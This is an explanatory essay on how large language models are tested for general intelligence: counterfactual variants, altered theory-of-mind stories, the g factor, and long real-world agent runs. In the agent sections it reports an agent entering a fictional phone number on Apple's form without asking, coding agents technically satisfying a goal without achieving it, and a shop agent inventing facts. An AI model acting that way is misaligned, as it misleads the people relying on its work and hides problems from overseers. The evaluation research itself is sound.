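But when scores are this close to 100%, a difference may not show. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1-preview did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. On ciphers, its results were similar for shifts of 12 and 13 when the message was likely, but worse for 12 when the message was less likely. It also generated far more hidden reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, even where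 its accuracy was nearly the same.

The effect of likely answers also persisted in o1-preview. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. This gap was wider in percentage points than GPT-4's, though o1-preview was much more accurate overall.

Models that don't reason at length before answering kept having trouble with uncommon shifts. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got at most 36% of natural messages exactly right at a shift of 12, and at most 20% of random ones. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) traced many of GPT-4o's errors to confusing the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet, which suggests that some failures on rare versions come from a small, specific slip rather than difficulty with the procedure. The paper also tested automatically generated instructions, which helped Llama 3.1 405B, a large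 open model, but made GPT-4o worse. The instructions may have helped Llama by explaining what to do when counting passes the end of the alphabet.

### Stories without the false belief

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of Kosinski's stories and made small changes that should have reversed or removed the character's false belief.

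In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. The other has the same plot as Lee's story about John, Mark and the cat. Ullman followed each story with an unfinished sentence, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and recorded the probability GPT-3.5 gave to each possible next word.

| Story | Change | Belief GPT-3.5 predicted | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
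| Popcorn | None | Chocolate (correct) | 99% |
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend Sam trusts has told her it is popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Cat | None | John thinks it is in the basket (correct) | 98% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | In the first container | 94% |
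| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | On the basket | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move it | In the basket | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved it | In the basket | 99% |

GPT-3.5 got all eight changed stories wrong, usually with great confidence. The last row is the most informative because the plot is nearly the same and only the question changes. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should know where it is. When Lee asked the early GPT-4 where each character thought the cat was, it answered correctly for Mark. That one answer is some evidence that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the story to a familiar pattern, since the pattern had led GPT-3.5 to the wrong answer.

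Ullman's results were also fragile. In the transparent-bag test, GPT-3.5 had to complete a second sentence, which said that Sam was delighted and loved eating something. It correctly answered "popcorn". An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate", apparently because the prompt contained an extra space. If an extra space can change the model's answer, the model isn't tracking beliefs very robustly, but an examiner who tries only one version of a prompt can also easily record the wrong result.

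Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication questions and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should report that it has learned to multiply with 99% success. This argument is fair against the claim that a model has learned a general method, but less so against the claim that it only usually predicts what people would say. Much of the later dispute came from confusing the two claims.

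In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out that researchers who say a model has theory of mind often mean that its answers match people's, while those who deny it often mean that the model doesn't arrive at its answers the way people do. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether animals recognise themselves, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself.

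They also warn about companies "training away" published failures one by one, and recommend testing open models that stay the same once released.

They also warn that a changed story is often more complicated, and that a model might get it wrong because it didn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. Ullman had assumed that people would find the changes trivial. In a 2024 experiment, Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on such stories, although the models did significantly worse than the people.

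A 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), provides direct evidence for this explanation. The study examined the errors that models made on Ullman's stories. Stating what the changes implied, such as that Sam could see into the transparent bag, fixed many of these errors. A model that needs this explained lacks common sense about plastic bags, which is still a defect, but it may be able to reason well about beliefs.

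Kosinski later had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Because the tasks were new, memorised wording is unlikely to explain most of its success. But the score is well below the adult level at which Bubeck had placed GPT-4 after talking to it.

### A scrambled alphabet

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy as well as people can. Hodel and West, and then Lewis and Mitchell, tested models on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, and the models did much worse. Both pairs concluded that the earlier success had depended on the puzzles resembling the training data.

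Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the puzzles required counting, a skill that has little to do with analogy. In one puzzle, the scrambled alphabet has k w b f z t near the beginning and q a h v g m further on, and the solver has to work out what "k w b f" changes to if "q a h v" changes to "q a h m". Since m comes two places after v in this alphabet, the last letter has to move two places, from f to t, and the answer is "k w b t". A solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list before looking for the rule, and language models of the time were bad at counting.

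Webb and colleagues therefore let a newer GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to use code, it usually wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions, then worked out the rule and applied it. On 120 problems, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of nearly 200 people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than the people. The results were nearly the same with a different scrambled alphabet, which is evidence against GPT-4 having memorized the published puzzles.

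Human performance on these problems wasn't very high. GPT-4 with code solved 70 of the 120 problems: 40 of the 60 in which letters moved by one place and 30 of the 60 in which they moved by two. But 23 of its 50 errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example. If "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters into the new alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. People make this type of error at a similar rate.

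The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve analogies it hadn't memorised. It is weaker evidence that counting had been the whole problem, because the two versions of GPT-4 got different prompts. The version without code had to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning too. Writing out the steps had helped GPT-4 a lot with arithmetic, so it may have helped here. The best support for the counting explanation comes from ten problems that involved extending a sequence. GPT-4 didn't use code to measure the interval in nine of them and got those wrong. It did in the tenth and got it right.

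The code did the hard part by turning a strange alphabet into ordinary numbers, but GPT-4 chose that translation itself, and people also solve unfamiliar problems by translating them into familiar ones. The result also shows a limit of the comprehension checks. A model can pass them and be able to reason with the new rule, yet still fail because the changed task needs another skill that the checks don't cover.

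### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun all eleven of Wu and colleagues' tasks on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The original questions would now be a poor test because Wu and colleagues put them online, along with the models' answers. But anyone can generate new sums in another base, and researchers have tried several similar variants.

Models now do almost as well on rare versions of easy tasks as on common ones, as o1-preview showed in 2024. Some larger changes no longer hurt performance much either. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many disguised planning tasks as ordinary ones in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, and the leading models of late 2026 do well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which seem a bigger change than a new number base.

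Smaller models still do worse when the task is changed. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a set of arithmetic problems with up to ten digits, in bases 7 and 10. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. On average, 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved, a larger share than for either base-7 addition or base-10 multiplication.

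Allowing 32 attempts is generous, and the number of attempts greatly affects the results. The smallest model solved only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first try, but 98% within 32 tries. It could clearly add in base 7, but a user who asked once would usually get a wrong answer. The same model never succeeded at base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar weakness in two small models trained with reinforcement learning. When the questions introduced rules that contradicted facts the models had learned, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In their written reasoning, the models used remembered facts instead of applying the new rule. Training a model to reason at length evidently doesn't guarantee that it will reason from the premises in the question.

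Some recent tests use the word "counterfactual" for a different kind of question, about what would have happened if something had been different. These questions are still hard for strong models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on open-ended questions of this kind, and all of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini predicted almost perfectly how a change would affect a computer program when it was given the value of every variable. When it had to infer a hidden value first, it got fewer than half of the questions right.

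## Would passing such tests show general intelligence?

Controlled studies can establish that a model adds by a general procedure, or that it keeps track of a character's beliefs when the plot changes. The claim that a model has general intelligence is broader, and people who agree on every result can still disagree about it because they define general intelligence differently. The Microsoft researchers took their definition from a newspaper statement about human IQ.

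### A definition from 1994

In 1994, the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson published *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* in the Wall Street Journal, with the signatures of 52 professors. She defined intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. She added that it is "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts", so passing the bar exam would not be enough to show intelligence by this definition.

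Gottfredson was responding to critics of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that argued, among other things, that racial groups differ in inborn intelligence. Several of the statement's 25 points concern average IQ differences between racial groups, and Gottfredson wrote that genes could contribute to them, a view that mainstream scientists now consider discredited. She invited 131 experts to sign, and 100 replied by the deadline. Of the 48 who declined, seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four disputed the concept of general intelligence itself.

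In *Linda Gottfredson*, Bjarnason (2023) drew attention to the source within weeks of the report's release. Bender and Hanna write in *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'* that after they told Bubeck about the source's context, he and his co-authors quickly removed both the citation and the definition. Bender and Hanna also argue that nobody can measure general intelligence and that the whole idea rests on racism.

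The history is a good reason not to cite Gottfredson, but it doesn't make the list of abilities wrong. Someone can agree that intelligence involves planning and reject everything she wrote about race. Removing the definition made the claim about AGI harder for readers of the later version to check.

Gottfredson's definition of intelligence was an odd fit for the report. She maintained that IQ tests measure intelligence well but do not measure creativity. Bubeck's team used her definition, but they tested GPT-4 mostly by other means and treated creativity as a large part of what they were looking for. The research on IQ tests, even if one accepts all of it, therefore does not support their method.

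### Which parts the team tested

The experiments covered most of the list, though the match is rough because many tasks drew on several abilities at once.

| Ability | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Putting the horn back on an altered unicorn | Success |
| Planning | Changing one number in an equation; a poem whose last line reverses its first | Failure |
| Solving problems | Mock programming interviews | Success |
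| Thinking abstractly | A proof about an unfamiliar function | Disputed |
| Grasping complex ideas | A rhyming proof about prime numbers | Success, on well-known material |
| Learning quickly | Using invented commands explained in the prompt | Success, except when commands worked backwards |
| Learning from experience | None across separate sessions | GPT-4 kept nothing |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. GPT-4 could use something a person had explained earlier in the same conversation, and worked examples in the prompt greatly improved the public version's sums in base 9. The improvement was lost when the conversation ended, and asking harder questions could not have changed that. To show learning from experience, a researcher would have to give a system the same kind of work in many separate sessions and find that its performance improved.

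It is debatable how much this should count against GPT-4. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories yet still reason well, and few people would deny that they are intelligent. But they had learned from experience before their amnesia began.

### From a score to an ability

As the mock job interviews showed, a test's construct validity depends on who takes it. A school can use a vocabulary test to help estimate a child's intelligence because children who know more words also tend to do better at other mental tasks. This doesn't work for a child who grew up speaking another language. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that a language model's designers determine its vocabulary, so we would learn nothing about its intelligence from its score. More generally, we use an IQ test to estimate how much human intelligence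 someone has, on the assumption that they have it, and that assumption is in dispute when the test taker is a machine.

Tests of school mathematics have the same problem. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a question that asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse. If a child gets the ordinary version right, a teacher can reasonably assume that the child knows which numbers matter, but that wasn't a safe assumption about those models.

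Roitblat also uses a puzzle about a chessboard with two opposite corners missing to argue that a right answer doesn't reveal the method behind it. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. They can't, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. But a program could also answer "no" after trying every arrangement, or because it had memorised the puzzle.

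Success can still be good evidence of which method a program used. On a much larger board, trying every arrangement would take far too long, while counting colours would take almost no extra time. A researcher who varied the board's size and shape could make the other explanations very unlikely without looking inside the program.

Psychologists describe the gap between a score and an ability as the difference between performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student who panics may perform badly.

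### Two ways to misjudge a machine

Millière and Rathkopf warn about two opposite biases. One is anthropomorphic bias, the tendency to attribute human qualities to a model without enough evidence. An examiner would show this bias if they concluded from one correct answer about the hidden cat that GPT-4 understood people as well as an adult does.

Anthropocentric bias is the tendency to hold models to human standards without a good reason. In one form, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, people deny that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from humans. In their example, a model with a general method for addition can add even if no person uses that method, whereas a model that looks up memorised sums in a giant table can't, because it will fail on a new sum. Claude really does use an unusual method, adding 36 and 59 with two parallel processes. Whether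 Claude can add depends on how well that method works on other numbers.

People can also show anthropocentric bias by treating every failure as proof that an ability is missing. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

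In another case, only the amount of computation changed. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal step as many times as the user wants before it answers. One test sentence described someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, but correctly favoured "glow sticks" after more.

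An enthusiast can use this reasoning to blame any failure on the test. To guard against this, Millière and Rathkopf propose treating each excuse as a hypothesis and checking it. If the model succeeds when given examples, tools or extra computation, the excuse was probably right, unless that help supplied the ability being tested. If nothing helps, the failure should count against the model.

Whether one of GPT-4's weaknesses is a side issue depends on the ability being tested. Its lack of room for intermediate steps was a side issue in arithmetic, because writing the steps down greatly raised its accuracy. But its lack of lasting memory can't be a side issue in a test of learning from experience, because retaining what one has learned is a large part of that ability.

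### Patterns inside a model

Researchers can also look for competence in a model's internal activity. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that meaningful patterns there are not evidence of AGI, because much simpler systems have them too. One of their examples was their untrained network, which held rough map coordinates. They also applied principal component analysis, which summarises many related numbers with a few, to interest rates on US government bonds. Nobody thinks this technique understands economics, yet its two main summary numbers closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, both of which are important to economists.

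They then tested FOMC-RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements from the US central bank. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula, called a linear probe, to predict inflation from the model's internal activity as it processed such statements. Next, they wrote new sentences about rising and falling prices and about rising and falling numbers of birds, including one warning that a shortage of doves might lead to "dovelation".

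The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising prices than for random noise, and lower inflation for sentences about falling prices. It showed the same pattern, though less strongly, for sentences about doves. A system that understood the economy should not link the number of doves to consumer prices, so Altmeyer and colleagues concluded that the probe's success was no sign of understanding.

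That conclusion is fair, but the bird test doesn't show that the model itself failed to distinguish birds from prices. The probe was a separate formula fitted only to a central bank's statements, so fitting it never required separating the two. The model might have represented the difference in a way that the probe didn't detect.

The argument doesn't directly apply to Sparks of AGI, which relied on what GPT-4 wrote and drew. An untrained network can't repair a drawing of a unicorn, even if it contains map coordinates. The argument is also weaker against experiments that change a model's internal activity and observe the effect. For example, Claude chose a different rhyme when Anthropic suppressed the concept "rabbit", which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

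Altmeyer and colleagues' demand for a comparison does apply to the Microsoft evidence. They want researchers to ask whether a system without general intelligence would have produced the same result, and to put the burden of proof on whoever claims AGI. The Microsoft team's comparisons with ChatGPT partly met that demand.

### The general factor

Psychologists define general intelligence by how test scores vary together across many people. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single hidden factor, *g*, explained this.

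To estimate such a factor, researchers give many people several tests, put the scores on a common scale, and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. They can then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, this sum captures a share of the variation equal to

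$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

With five tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is 52%. In people it is typically 40–60%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Part of this came from progress over time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed that trend, the average correlation was 0.71 and the factor still accounted for 77%.

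He also looked at each period separately, using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share captured by the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor rose while every laboratory was building larger versions of the same kind of model, and fell as the laboratories began to specialise in reasoning, programming and the use of tools. This is plausible, but the first row covers three models and the last covers four, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Average scores on the five-benchmark version also rose from 59% to 80% between the middle two periods. As scores approach the maximum, the differences between models shrink, which can weaken the correlations even if no laboratory has specialised.

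His evidence for trade-offs is weaker still. When he subtracted the general factor from the five benchmarks, the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24, and he took this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the factor gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so each model's remaining scores must add up to almost zero. If they vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about

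$$-\frac{1}{K-1} = -\frac{1}{4}$$

whether or not any trade-off exists. The particular pairs are more informative. Advanced mathematics and science still went together after the subtraction, as did programming and school arithmetic.

A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. If every model wrote good essays and added badly, the models could still rank in the same order on both tasks, giving a perfect rank correlation. GPT-4's mix of Olympiad mathematics and arithmetic errors therefore doesn't contradict Krakauer's result. Ranking models against each other is easier than placing models and people on a single scale, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) questions whether intelligence has a single ranking.

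The cause of the factor is also unclear. It might reflect one underlying ability, but language models also share much of their training data, and different tests may draw on overlapping sets of small skills. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, note that this kind of analysis can show that a common cause is possible without ruling out the alternatives. Because a correlation requires many test-takers, no experiment on GPT-4 alone could have shown general intelligence in this sense. Krakauer's method only ranks language models against each other. It puts GPT-4 at 58 on a scale where the weakest of his nineteen models scores 0 and the strongest scores 100.

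### Breadth or learning

Most people who call a language model generally intelligent mean that it can do many different things. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think researchers should measure this breadth directly and stop looking for a hidden property called intelligence. They define the generality of a model $M$ as

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is how well the model does at task $t$, and $Q$ specifies how often each task comes up. In other words, it is the model's average success on a task picked at random.

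The result depends heavily on $Q$. A model that succeeds at 90% of short questions and 10% of jobs that last for weeks would average 82% if nine tasks in ten were short questions, but 18% if nine in ten were long jobs. GPT-4 looked very general to researchers who spent months asking it questions, but would have looked much less general to an employer who needed it to remember last week's work.

Dhar and colleagues add that averages can hide where a model fails. A system that misses only the hardest tasks is more predictable than one that misses easy ones at random, even if their averages are equal. GPT-4 would do worse on a measure that included this predictability than on the average alone. Altmeyer and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether breadth shows intelligence, remarking that a Swiss army knife is a good general-purpose tool but nobody wonders whether it is intelligent.

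Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors emphasise that choosing which tasks count is partly a judgement about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which GPT-4 clearly did not do. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, proposed that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. A text-only model fails that test however well it reasons. By contrast, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue in a Nature commentary that today's systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports.

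Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) respond to this disagreement in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* by recommending that the field choose other goals. Their co-authors include Talia Ringer, who criticized the Microsoft report in 2023.

Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, rejects breadth as a measure of intelligence. He argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, similarly treats adaptation as the core of intelligence.

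Suppose two programs both get 90% of base-9 sums right, one after sixteen examples and the other after a million. They are equal in breadth, but on Chollet's view the program that needed sixteen is far more intelligent, as long as it didn't start with more relevant knowledge. The Microsoft experiments can't show how GPT-4 compares with a person on this measure, because the team didn't know what the model had been trained on.

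The answer also depends on when one starts counting practice. GPT-4's improvement on base-9 sums after sixteen examples looks like fast learning if one counts from the start of the prompt. If training counts too, language models look extremely slow, because they process far more text than a child encounters. One could reply that a child's brain was shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, but nobody has a convincing way to convert that into an amount of text. The same uncertainty applies to the leading models of late 2026, which master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in few moves, but only after an enormous amount of training.

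## How is open-ended testing done with today's systems?

Bubeck's team mostly gave GPT-4 one question at a time and read the answer. The leading systems of 2026 often work as agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use a computer, see the result of each action, and keep working for hours or days. A single question reveals little about whether an agent can do a week's work, and a few researchers can't write enough questions to cover everything a modern system can do. Some evaluators therefore give an agent one long, real job and study everything it does. Others have a second model write thousands of questions at a time and grade the answers.

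### Long jobs in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues call the long jobs open-world evaluations. They list five features that set these apart from benchmarks, though a test need not have all of them:

- The agent works in a live setting, with real customers, services or websites, and not in a sealed-off environment (a sandbox).
- The job would take a person days or weeks, and its steps depend on each other.
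- There is only one task, or a handful.
- People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability being tested.
- The researchers judge the result mainly by reading the log, the full record of what the agent wrote and did.

The boundary between open-world evaluations and benchmarks is loose. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for experts to mark by hand, which makes it similar to an open-world evaluation. But people often report results from a version marked by a model, and that version is much more like a benchmark.

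In June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. The agent managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks, but it lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models, the shop made a weekly profit. Then staff at the Wall Street Journal, who had been asked to look for weaknesses, talked the agent into giving away its stock. A benchmark made of pricing problems would probably have missed this weakness, because it only matters when a customer tries to exploit it. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where its duties include hiring people.

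In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude build a C compiler. The work took two weeks and ran in a sandbox, with extensive tests that the agent could use to check its own work. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding test suite for GCC, a standard compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel and the game Doom. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off. When the compiler reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. Users complained that it failed to compile "hello world", the first program most beginners write.

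People disagreed sharply about how impressive the compiler was. Kapoor and colleagues attributed this to Carlini not specifying what he was measuring. The compiler is very strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-defined job, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software other people would want to use.

A long test can also expose a weakness that would look trivial in a short one. In early 2025, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Pokémon Red. The model could fight battles and use the menus, but it got stuck in one cave for about 80 hours, while most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours.

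### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues also run their own open-world evaluations, in a series called CRUX. In the first, they asked an agent to create an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks test whether a model can write code, but almost no one had tested whether it could handle the process of publishing an app, which involves security certificates, a privacy policy at a public address, several questionnaires, and a review by Apple staff whom the researchers don't control. The app could be simple. The agent would succeed if Apple published it, and the researchers would also count how often the agent needed help with something it should have been able to do alone.

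The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer over long periods. The agent got full control of a virtual Mac, along with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. They told the agent that they were testing it and would count unnecessary requests for help, but that it could freely hand them obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They then did two dry runs, which stopped before any contact with Apple, and fixed the bugs they found in the setup.

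In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. OpenClaw then woke the agent every five minutes to check for a reply. Apple took ten days to approve the app.

The run cost $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking for the reply. Partway through the wait, without being told to save money, the agent began keeping shorter notes and handing the checks to subagents, which are separate sessions that don't carry the whole history. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost about $8,400.

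People stepped in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or to a crash in OpenClaw. For example, Apple prevents software from approving its two-factor login prompts. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent asked for help when it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. When someone suggested reusing them, the agent searched again and found a stored key that let it continue without logging in.

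Apple's form also asked for a phone number. The agent had asked about the login details, but this time it entered a number reserved for use in fiction without asking. Apple approved the app, and the researchers discovered the made-up number only in a later round of reading the logs. The finished app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store page showed a badly formatted screenshot. Someone who knew only that Apple had published the app would have missed these problems and recorded a success.

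### What a single run can show

The App Store result is an existence proof, and a better one than most from 2023, because Apple made the decision and the researchers published the log. But it is weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a success rate below 5% would succeed on its only attempt less than 5% of the time, so one success rules out only those rates at the usual 95% confidence level. The dry runs don't narrow the range further, since they never reached Apple.

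This may be enough to answer Kapoor and colleagues' question, which was whether app stores should prepare for floods of automated submissions. Even if only one attempt in twenty succeeded, building and submitting would cost a spammer about $500 per published app, plus the cost of checking for replies, which is easy to reduce. That is cheap enough to worry Apple, and the researchers warned the company four weeks before they published. A business that wanted to rely on such an agent would need many more runs.

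Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would have handled a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge limits that apply to open-world evaluations in general. Judging the work often takes an expert a long time. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and the internet changes in the meantime, so an agent that tries the same job a year later may find a description of how to do it, such as the App Store log, which is now public.

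It can also be difficult to separate the agent's work from the help it received. The researchers admit that counting the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. In another case from their survey, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Left alone, both agents found ways to technically satisfy the goal without achieving it. With a person guiding it, one of them succeeded, and its network could do calculations that were not in its training data. This shows what a person and an agent can do together, but not how much the agent contributed.

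### Research as a harder test

For a later CRUX experiment, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, made sure the tasks were new by taking the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has drifted from what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

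They rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

The logs help explain why. In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas would work, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that. Both used less than half their budget. Their papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread.

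The engineering went much better. The agents rented computers, repaired them when they crashed, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers with very little help. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures wrongly expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. An evaluator would have misjudged the agents by looking only at the two rejections or only at the engineering.

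Using the original authors as judges has drawbacks, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers for anonymous review, but a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances, which again leaves readers with chosen examples. Anonymous review is also very inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

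Five runs on two questions is a small sample, although a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Developers have since released stronger models. The same team plans to repeat such tests regularly, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

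### Models that invent the questions

Open-world evaluations are slow and expensive, so they can cover only a few of the things a model might do. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, went for breadth instead. In their method, one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another model, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model. The method repeats the following steps:

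1. The scientist receives a random sample of the tasks found so far. At the start, these are trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes a short program containing the instructions and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves them, and adjusts the difficulty.
3. A filter compares the proposal with the most similar tasks already in the collection. The scientist discards it if it isn't "interestingly new".
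4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. A program scores the answers where there is one right answer, and a model acts as judge where there isn't.
5. The result goes into the collection, as an ability if the subject succeeds consistently and as a weakness if it fails consistently.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which another program grouped into 25 clusters, such as puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Each task cost about ten cents to create. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that Lu and colleagues could not find online, but it failed to give the next three symbols in a simple pattern. About a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from running out of new tasks.

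The choice of scientist model affects what the search finds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters. Many were more abstract, including one about designing a language for underwater creatures that navigate by echo. Human examiners surely differ in the same way, but it would be hard to repeat the work of the fourteen Microsoft researchers with a different group and compare the results. When the examiner is a model, researchers can replace it with another and measure the effect.

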